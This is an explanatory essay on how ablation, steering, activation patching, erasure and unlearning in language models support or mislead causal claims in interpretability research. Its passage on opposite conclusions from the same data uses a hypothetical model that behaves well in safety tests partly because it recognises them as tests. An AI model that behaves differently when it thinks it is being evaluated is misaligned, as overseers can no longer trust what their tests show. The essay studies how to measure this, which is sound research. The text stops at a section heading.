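# How far interventions on language models can be trusted as measurements in alignment research

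## What does it mean to measure a model by intervening on it?

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), performs a long series of arithmetic steps on them, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Engineers can list every step and still have little idea why the model refused one request and went along with another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that, in an obvious sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about such a network. They lack an explanation at a level people can use, for instance that the model refused because it classified the question as being about weapons.

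Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to find out when they don't, often try to explain a model's behaviour by changing the model. They delete a component and see which ability is lost, push the model's internal state towards some concept, or retrain the model to forget a subject and then test what it can still do. An intervention is a deliberate change like these, made to learn something from the result. It works as a measurement because the researcher measures how much the behaviour changed and infers what the behaviour depended on. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the intervention changed what the researcher meant to change and nothing else.

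### Layers, activations and directions

Training fixes a model's weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from a particular input to an output, so they differ every time. Nearly all recent language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers of similar design. At each token position a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) runs up through the stack. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back in:

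$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ writes})$$

This running vector is the residual stream. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare it to an addressable memory that the parts of each layer read from and write to. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer wrote can still be there at the end, and so can anything an experimenter adds at a middle layer.

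Single numbers in the stream rarely correspond to single concepts. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction, that is, to a particular mixture of all the numbers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a weighted sum,

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input ("is written in French", say) and $w_i$ is its direction. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, and then a readout along one of them also picks up its neighbours. Take two directions of length one whose overlap (their dot product) is 0.3. Push the activation 10 units along one of them, and the reading along the other goes up by 3, though nobody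 meant to touch it. The formula comes from toy models, where the researcher chooses the features. In a trained model the features are usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate the directions.

The easiest way to get evidence that a direction stands for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the concept off the activations. But the model may never use a concept that a probe can read. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples even though the word plays no role in how the pond works. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which followed models over eight training checkpoints, reports that representations became readable before interventions on them had effects. Its preregistered hypotheses about the timing failed, so it offers this pattern as a description, not a law. To find out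 whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers have to intervene on that representation.

### Five ways to intervene

It helps to treat a network as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does, as a chain of equations, each of which computes its values from the result of the one before. A small network is then

$$X \to H_1 \to H_2 \to Y,$$

where each arrow stands for one equation, $X$ is the input, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the hidden activations and $Y$ is the output. An intervention on the activations replaces one of these equations, or the value it yields, and lets the rest run as before. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) has a very small example, a network that computes a logical function of two inputs, with a positive output counting as "true". On the input [0, 1] its two hidden units take the values −0.34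 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, so "false". Force the first hidden unit to 1.34 while keeping the same input, and the output becomes 0.48: "true".

*Ablation* removes the contribution of a component or direction. The crudest version sets a neuron to zero. Others put in the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on some different input. To ablate a direction $r$ of length one, the experimenter subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

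$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

If the reading $h \cdot r$ was 7, it is 0 afterwards, and everything at right angles to $r$ stays where it was.

*Steering* adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ during the run, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Millière and Buckner give a clear example from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts alone. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations for whether a square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an opponent's disc. When they steered the representation of an empty square towards "current player", the model's move predictions changed to fit a board with that player's disc on the square.

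*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the activations. Then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which would ordinarily produce "Berlin", and swap in the saved activation of a single component. If "Paris" comes out, that component was carrying something that matters to the answer. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the patched output as

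$$y_{\text{patched}} = f_{>\ell}(h_{\text{source}}),$$

where $f_{>\ell}$ stands for everything after layer $\ell$ and the "source" is the run that supplies the activation. If the experimenter replaces the entire layer at every position, the result is trivial, since the rest of the network simply finishes the source run. The experiment becomes informative when only a part goes across, such as one attention head or one token position. Researchers call the resulting change in the output the indirect effect of that part, which they treat as a mediator between input and output, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains. Usage is loose, though: *Causal Abstraction* notes that some writers count ablations, and even edits closer to steering, as activation patching.

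*Concept erasure* changes the activations until no classifier of a given kind can detect a chosen property in them. In the method of Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), the researcher trains a linear probe to tell singular nouns from plural ones, removes the direction the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. Each round performs the same subtraction as ablating a direction, but the rounds continue until new probes fail. Because the probes are linear, information that only a nonlinear probe could detect may remain.

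*Unlearning* changes a model's weights to make it behave as if it had never learned some body of knowledge. Because the weights change, the effect is present on every later run. Eldan and Russinovich made a version of the open model Llama 2 that was supposed to have no knowledge of Harry Potter. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) includes it among three test cases as a narrow intervention, meaning one intended to leave other behaviour nearly unchanged.

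### From a changed output to a claim about the model

When changing X in a model changes behaviour Y, researchers usually infer that Y depends on X. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, illustrates this with a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. Patching one module in the first block raises the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change the network's answer, and the review concludes from such a change that the patched activation drives the result. Millière and Buckner describe the same inference for concept erasure, where a drop in performance after a property is removed is taken to show that the model was using that property.

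Some papers define their terms more strictly. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) looks for internal features that help a model reason in languages with little training data. It counts a set of features as sufficient if activating them improves reasoning in such a language, as necessary if suppressing them worsens reasoning in a well-resourced one, and as specific if matched random features don't have the same effect. These are working definitions for one trained model under one way of intervening, and the paper doesn't claim that the features are necessary in any stronger sense. The specificity requirement is important because without it, a feature would count as necessary whenever suppressing it left the model too impaired to reason at all.

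We can also infer that Y does not depend on X if changing X leaves Y the same. This inference is easier to get wrong, because an intervention that misses its target also leaves Y the same. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) planted a cue in a model's prompt, a statement from a supposed authority naming a wrong answer, and tested whether the model's later explanation of its choice was causally sensitive to that cue. Three ways of estimating the sensitivity produced no evidence of it that survived the controls. The paper limits this finding to the interventions, sites, strengths and outcome measures it used, and leaves open whether the explanation has causal access to the cue.

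*Lagged Coupling* gives stronger evidence for its null results. Its experiments varied the strength of the intervention and the response stayed flat throughout, which is decent evidence against the simplest objection, that the intervention was too weak. This does little to rule out the possibility that the model also stores the same information somewhere the edit didn't reach. The paper limits its claims to edits of activations at run time and leaves trained interventions across several components to future work.

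### What an ideal intervention would be

Philosophers of science have long asked what conditions a manipulation must meet before it can support a causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts with the example of a barometer. Its reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both, but setting the needle by hand does not bring on a storm. Manipulation can separate causes from mere correlates in this way, but only if the experimenter is careful. Someone who checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match will find that the needle predicts storms as well as ever. Similarly, when doctors give patients a drug that does nothing, the patients may recover because being treated made them feel better, not because of the drug.

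What is wanted is a "surgical" change, one that can reach the outcome only by way of the thing changed. The philosopher James Woodward spelled this out as four conditions on an intervention $I$ that changes $X$ in order to test its effect on $Y$:

- $I$ alone fixes the value of $X$, and cuts $X$ off from its usual causes.
- $I$ does not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$. The placebo effect breaks this condition.
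- Nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. The experimenter who peeks at the air pressure breaks this one.
- $I$ leaves all other causes of $Y$ as they were, except those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

An intervention on $X$ is "fat-handed" when it also changes, in Woodward's words, "other variables that are not on this route and that affect Y", where the route is the causal path from $X$ to $Y$. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) quotes this definition and states that an ideal intervention lets us conclude that the change in $X$, and not some confounder, produced the change in $Y$. Formal methods for working out causal structure from experiments often assume that interventions are ideal, as *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) does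 for experiments that perturb genes.

An experimenter who sets a hidden unit in a language model to 1.34 gets exactly 1.34, and every other equation in the network stays the same. Few experiments in biology allow such precise control. But the eventual claim is almost always about something like "knowledge of Harry Potter" or "the concept of honesty", and the edited unit, direction or weights are only a stand-in for it. An edit can therefore change exactly the numbers the experimenter intended and still be fat-handed with respect to the concept, meaning that it affects other things as well.

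*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses the example of total cholesterol, which combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which increases the risk of it. "Raise total cholesterol" can therefore describe more than one intervention. Two trials could raise it by the same amount, one through HDL and the other through LDL, and get opposite results even with no confounding or random error. A direction labelled "honesty" in a language model might well also combine components that have different effects.

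Psychologists have had this problem for longer. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that interventions on mental states are typically fat-handed, meaning that they change more than their target. They discuss research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Some experimenters tried to deplete people's self-control by having them resist cookies, but this may also sap motivation or make people angry, and either could make them do worse on the next task. Another common method, having people cross out letters according to complicated rules, may not have changed self-control at all. When Wimmer and colleagues tested it directly in 2019, they found no evidence that it did.

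Eronen and Bringmann also stress how hard it is to check what a psychological intervention did, since mental states can only be measured indirectly. Researchers working on language models are better off because they can record every activation before and after an intervention. But they still have to know which patterns in those activations amount to the concept, which was the original difficulty.

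### Three ways to fall short

Incomplete erasure means that an intervention fails to remove all of its target. For example, an experimenter may ablate one direction for grammatical number while the model carries the same information along another, or unlearning may suppress the usual answers about Harry Potter while a differently worded question still elicits them. In Woodward's terms, $I$ does not fully control $X$. Steering breaks that condition almost by definition, because adding a vector shifts the activation's value along a direction but the input can still change that value as before. Interventions that influence a variable without fully controlling it are called "soft". Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both soft and fat-handed, which can easily be true of steering vectors too.

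An off-target effect is a change in a specific property other than the target, and this change may itself alter the measured behaviour. Overlapping directions make such effects likely. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards particular languages, acknowledges that any linear edit can affect several functions, even if the edit looks sparse in the experimenter's chosen coordinates, and limits its causal claims accordingly.

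Collateral damage is a general loss of ability or coherence. If you push any activation hard enough in any direction, the model begins to make mistakes, repeat itself or ignore instructions. This is a form of fat-handedness, since the damage reaches the behaviour by a route that bypasses the target, but it has a separate name because different checks catch it. A test of general ability will often show collateral damage, and so will a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector. Both can miss a specific off-target effect. For example, a steering vector might make a model more obedient without lowering its score on a mathematics exam.

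### The same data, opposite conclusions

A hypothetical example shows how much these errors matter. A team suspects that a model behaves well in safety tests partly because it recognises them as tests, so the team builds a steering vector meant to suppress that recognition. In the tests, the model misbehaves in 2% of cases without steering, 10% with the steering vector, and 6% with a random vector of the same size. The example treats these rates as exact, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

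The simplest model of what happened adds the contributions up:

$$\text{observed change} = e \times t + o + d$$

Here $t$ is the change in misbehaviour the team wants to measure, the one that would follow if the recognition vanished completely and nothing else changed. The share of the recognition that the vector removed is $e$, between 0 and 1. The off-target effect is $o$; for example, the vector might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse. The effect of general damage to the model is $d$.

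The observed change is 8 points. The random vector raised misbehaviour by 4 points, and if it did the same general damage as the steering vector and nothing else, then $d$ is 4. That leaves 4 points for $e \times t + o$, so $t = (4 - o)/e$. The team can't calculate $t$ from the three misbehaviour rates alone, because they don't determine $e$ or $o$.

| Share removed ($e$) | Off-target effect ($o$) | Implied true effect ($t$) |
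|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 0 |

Suppose the vector removed half of the recognition and had no off-target effect. Then the true effect is 8 points, and the model would misbehave five times as often in a setting it did not take for a test as it does in the ordinary tests. Now suppose the vector also weakened refusals, and that this alone added 4 points. Then the true effect is zero, and recognising the test made no difference to the model's behaviour. Both conclusions are consistent with the same three numbers, so the team needs separate evidence about $e$ and $o$ to choose between them.

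Dividing by $e$ magnifies errors in $o$ and $d$. Each point of error in either becomes 2 points of error in $t$ when $e$ is 0.5, and 10 points when $e$ is 0.1. A gentle intervention may well do less damage, but if it also removes less of the target, any remaining errors are magnified more.

A null result is no safer, because $e \times t + o$ can equal zero even when the true effect $e$ does not. If the steering vector had produced 6% misbehaviour, the same as the random one, the team might have reported that recognition plays no role. The true effect could still have been 8 points if the vector removed half the target and an off-target effect, such as a boost to general caution, lowered misbehaviour by 4 points.

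All of this assumes that the contributions add, which may not be true in real networks. With $o = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, the formula gives $t = -4$ points, which would push a 2% misbehaviour rate below zero. The term $e \times t$ also assumes that removing half the target gives half the effect, but a model might behave the same until its recognition of the test falls below some threshold and then change all at once.

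Interactions are a bigger problem for the formula than either of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when causes combine non-linearly, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, so a causal effect exists only relative to those values. Suppose the model fails to recognise the test and its refusals are also weaker, and that neither change alone has any effect on misbehaviour but both together add 4 points. Then $t$ and $o$ are both zero, and the 4-point increase belongs to neither.

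## What does a change in behaviour after an ablation show?

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Interpretability researchers have studied this task, called indirect object identification, more closely than almost any other, and much of what they know about ablation comes from it. In a typical experiment, they remove one attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between token positions, and measure how far the logit for "Mary" falls relative to the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

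The fall in performance after ablating an attention head can make the head look more or less important than it is. The fall is larger if whatever the experimenter puts in place of the head's output does harm of its own, and smaller if later parts of the network make up for the loss.

### What takes the place of the missing part

When an experimenter ablates an attention head, the later layers still receive some value in place of the head's output, and the experimenter has to choose that value. Suppose one number in the head's output averages 5 over many prompts and is 7 on this one. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0, which removes all of it. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, which removes only the 2 that is specific to this prompt. Resample ablation replaces it with the number from another prompt, perhaps 4. Optimal ablation replaces it with the constant that lets the model perform best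 without the head.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | How it can push the model off-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What if the part wrote nothing? | The part may never output anything close to zero |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of prompts | How much depends on what varies across that set? | No single prompt need produce the average |
| Resample | The value from another prompt | What if the part had processed a different prompt? | The value is natural, but it may clash with the rest of the run |
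| Optimal | The constant with the lowest loss | How well could the model do without this part's information? | The constant may still be one that no prompt produces |

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified which attention heads of GPT-2 small perform the indirect-object task. They chose mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every sentence in the task repeats one name and an average over those sentences would have kept that clue.

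Mean ablation isn't always the better choice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studied attention heads that emerge during training for reasoning, and found that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It used zero ablation instead, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary "under complete removal".

### Lost information and misleading replacements

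*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a part's output can hurt the model. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the prompt, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is harm from the new value itself. For example, a resampled output might bring "Gary" into a sentence about Mary and John. The later layers then process a different sentence, or a contradictory mixture of a kind that never occurred in training.

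Optimal ablation tries to isolate deletion. It fixes the part at the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss}\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output on prompt $x$ and $M(x,a)$ is its output with the part held at $a$. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Zero, mean and resample ablation, in their standard forms, also use values that don't depend on the prompt, so all four methods delete the same information. If a method draws its replacement at random, its loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and the best constant can't do worse than that average. The loss under optimal ablation is therefore a floor, and any loss above the floor comes from spoofing.

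On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main part of each layer, which works on one token position at a time). For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. By this accounting, nearly nine tenths of the loss from zero-ablating a typical component does not come from removing the information the component carried.

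Changing the ablation method can alter the size of the effects more than the ranking of components. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. The first MLP had the largest effect under zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with activations from another prompt, but the size of the effects depended on the method.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can even reverse its signal instead of removing it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons that help a model judge statements true or false, and put every possible replacement value on one scale. On this scale, +1 is the neuron's ordinary value and −1 is its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. At the midpoint, 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement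 and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is then an activation of 3, and each unit on the scale is an activation difference of 1, so an activation of zero is at −3. An experimenter who sets the neuron to zero to remove the signal for "true" instead inserts a signal for "false" three times as strong as the natural one.

Optimal ablation has limits too. Li and Janson acknowledge that every available constant may carry some misleading information. Searching for the constant with the lowest loss also doesn't prevent later layers from compensating. If one constant triggers more compensation than the others, the search will tend to select it.

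### When later layers make up the loss

Wang and colleagues describe a circuit, a subset of the network's components that together perform a task, made up of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others (the S-inhibition heads) use this to turn attention away from John, and three name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Before any heads were removed, the correct name's logit exceeded the other's by 3.56 on average. To check that they had found all the name movers, the researchers removed the three known ones together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name mover heads". They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that encourages it by switching off parts of the network at random.

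McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit if everything else stays the same. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with values from other prompts and all later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

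Two responses accounted for the difference. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that ordinarily suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Take an invented head that contributes 1.0 logit to the right answer, and suppose later layers restore 0.7 when it is gone. Ablation then shows a drop of 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the hidden part as

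$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.3 - (-1.0) = 0.7.$$

If a second head contributes only 0.5 but no other component compensates for its loss, ablating it shows a drop of 0.5, and it ranks above the first. Spoofing can hide this problem. If the replacement value for the first head itself does 0.7 of harm, the measured drop is 1.0, which matches the head's direct effect only by accident.

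Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside narrow tasks by resample-ablating single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and will still stand out after partial repair. However, an experimenter may wrongly include or leave out heads near the cutoff.

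Part of the repair involves no other component at all. Before the final readout, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so everything left in it gets scaled up. Rushing and Nanda write the change as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a head worth 1.0, the change is 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82. Rescaling alone has hidden 0.18 of the head's contribution. They estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and treat the figure as a rough indication. In the true-or-false experiments of Ahmad and colleagues it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, so the share clearly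 varies with the model and the measure.

### Was the compensation there all along?

The missing 0.7 in the invented example could have two causes. A later head might act as a backup, writing nothing in the normal run and 0.7 after the ablation. Or a later neuron might respond to the first head by writing −0.7 in the normal run, and write nothing once that head is removed. In the second case, the first head's net contribution was 0.3, so the ablation measured it correctly and the direct effect of 1.0 overstated it. Removing the first head and the later component together would distinguish the cases, because the drop would be 1.0 with a backup head and 0.3 with a cancelling neuron.

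Neither case breaks Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention, because the later components respond only to the change in the head. Ablation correctly shows what the model would lose without the head. But researchers often want to know what the head does in the intact model, and the ablation result is misleading when read that way.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is generally a standing response that deletion merely exposes. They set the main truth-signalling neurons of four models to several points on their scale and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. Instead the contributions followed straight lines,

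$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the position on the scale, $\gamma$ is a fixed slope and "own" is the contribution at the midpoint. Of 81 later components that the intervention could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which means that the component helps more as the main signal weakens. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten reachable heads fitted the law, all with negative slopes.

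The lines also predicted intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had held out, though more closely in some models than in others. The law applies only between the two natural values, and it doesn't rule out backup components that contribute nothing in normal runs. For example, with own = 0.7 and $\gamma$ = −0.7, a component contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$, the normal run, but 0.7 at the midpoint.

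*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that opposition is part of normal processing. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. Strengthening the earlier layer's output strengthened the correction, and removing that output entirely could even make the next layer write in the direction of the missing output. GPT-2 doesn't have this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads in the indirect-object task.

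For those heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score taken from single components in the intact model can always distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant head. Its method ablates each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score from the intact model. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to disturbance in general. When Gong and colleagues held the recovered heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers, performance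 fell sharply.

Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that had been suppressing the answer almost completely stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backups didn't reproduce the backups' response, so something less direct must trigger it.

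### One circuit, many scores

Researchers test a proposed circuit by keeping it and ablating everything else. If the circuit alone does the task nearly as well as the full model, they call it faithful. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the procedure. They list six choices behind any such test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy a good run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. For the indirect-object circuit, scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation,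 lower when ablating at every position than only at those specified in the circuit's description, and higher when ablating connections than whole heads. The test closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which used the specified positions, gave a median score well over 100%, while other combinations gave scores below 0%.

The order of averaging also affects the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences first, we get 2.25 for the full model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. If we instead calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found large variation between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average even if it overshoots on some prompts and fails on others.

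They conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit must include the components that work this out in order to pass. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. They confirmed this in a tiny transformer built to run a known program. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input, and it belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

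*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used zero, mean and resample ablation to test the components that seemed to produce a prediction. Removing those components gave results within seven points of each other across the three methods. When the other components were ablated instead, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation. It survived most often with zero ablation because that method also deletes the components that normally work against the prediction. The choice of ablation therefore matters much more for claims that a circuit is sufficient than for claims that it is necessary.

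*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the ablation type and other choices, using only options from published code, and found that the resulting circuits had essentially unrelated functions. They were still more stable than random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on the paper's measure of instability), so the search does find something. The study covers one model and one task.

Li and Janson partly defend the circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. The hand-built circuit may do badly under the other three methods mainly because the replacement values outside it do so much harm.

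### What is left of the indirect-object circuit

The findings about the main heads have largely been replicated. *MURANO* (2026) reran the experiment, replacing one head's output at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt. The three name movers had the three strongest effects in favour of the right name, and two heads that Wang and colleagues had described as working against it had the two strongest effects in the other direction. The finding about S-inhibition heads was replicated for two of the three name movers.

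GPT-2 small can do the task almost as well without the name movers, contrary to the claim that it needs them. When *MURANO* mean-ablated all three, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. In Gong and colleagues' version, it fell by 0.28 from 2.57. The original drop was also small, at 5%. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes their role in this task, not a special type of head.

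The circuit was also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left a gap of 3.09 between the two, out of the original 3.56. Adding the heads that Gong and colleagues' method selects roughly halved their own measure of incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that each combination of method and metric recovers a different part of the known circuit, and none recovers all of it. Any report of the 87% figure should describe the test that produced it.

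### What an ablation result has to report

A reader can't interpret "removing head 9 lowered performance by 10%" without knowing several other things:

- The replacement value, and the prompts it came from if it is a mean or a resampled value. A second type of ablation is a cheap check, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means for this reason.
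- What the experimenter replaced: whole components or single connections, at which positions, inside the circuit or outside it. Miller and colleagues recommend that anyone who describes a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections.
- The metric and its zero point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scales faithfulness so that the full model scores 1 and a model with everything ablated scores 0. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports scores below zero as they are, because the sign carries information.
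- The spread across prompts, and whether the result changes with a new sample of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) keeps this kind of instability apart from the kind that comes from the choice of method, since more data can cure only the first.
- The direct effect next to the total effect. If the direct effect is large and the total effect small, the experimenter should remove the component together with its likely backups before calling it unimportant, and compare the result with matched sets of other heads.

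Rushing and Nanda also advise keeping the model close to its normal range, by avoiding zero ablation or by freezing the normalisation factor during the ablation. They suggest patching single paths instead of whole components, though patching can open pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

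## Does activation patching reveal the mechanism a model normally uses?

When patching in an activation from another run changes the model's answer to match that run, this shows only that the new internal state can produce the answer. The model may never be in that state on ordinary inputs, and it may normally reach the answer in another way. A successful patch is therefore not enough to support the conclusion researchers usually draw, that the patched component carries the relevant information and that the model uses it to reach its answer.

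### Patching a component, then a direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with landmarks. Copying one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" may change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

A whole component usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers often swap only one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on the two prompts, patching from A into B gives

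$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

Suppose the reading along $v$ is 7 for the Eiffel Tower and 2 for the Colosseum. The patch adds 5 units along $v$ to the Colosseum activation, so the patched activation has the Eiffel Tower run's reading along $v$ and the Colosseum run's values in every direction at right angles to $v$.

To do this, the experimenter has to know which direction to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the direction from examples. The experimenter first writes a small algorithm that the model might be using. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm could determine whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name. The position of the repeated name is a variable with two possible values,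 so a single direction could encode it.

The search then patches along a candidate direction between many pairs of prompts. After each patch, it compares the model's answer with the answer the algorithm would give if the position variable had the other prompt's value. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to improve the match, without changing the model's weights. Finally, the experimenter tests the direction on new pairs. The interchange accuracy is the share of these patches that give the predicted answer.

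Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the general form of the swap as

$$\hat h = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{target}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a learned, invertible transformation that expresses the activation in new coordinates, and $D$ selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. The formula takes those coordinates from the source run and the rest from the target run, then transforms the result back to the original coordinates.

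The training rewards only the final answer, so a direction that produces the right answer through a mechanism the model never uses scores as well as one that the model relies on.

### A pathway that the patch itself opens

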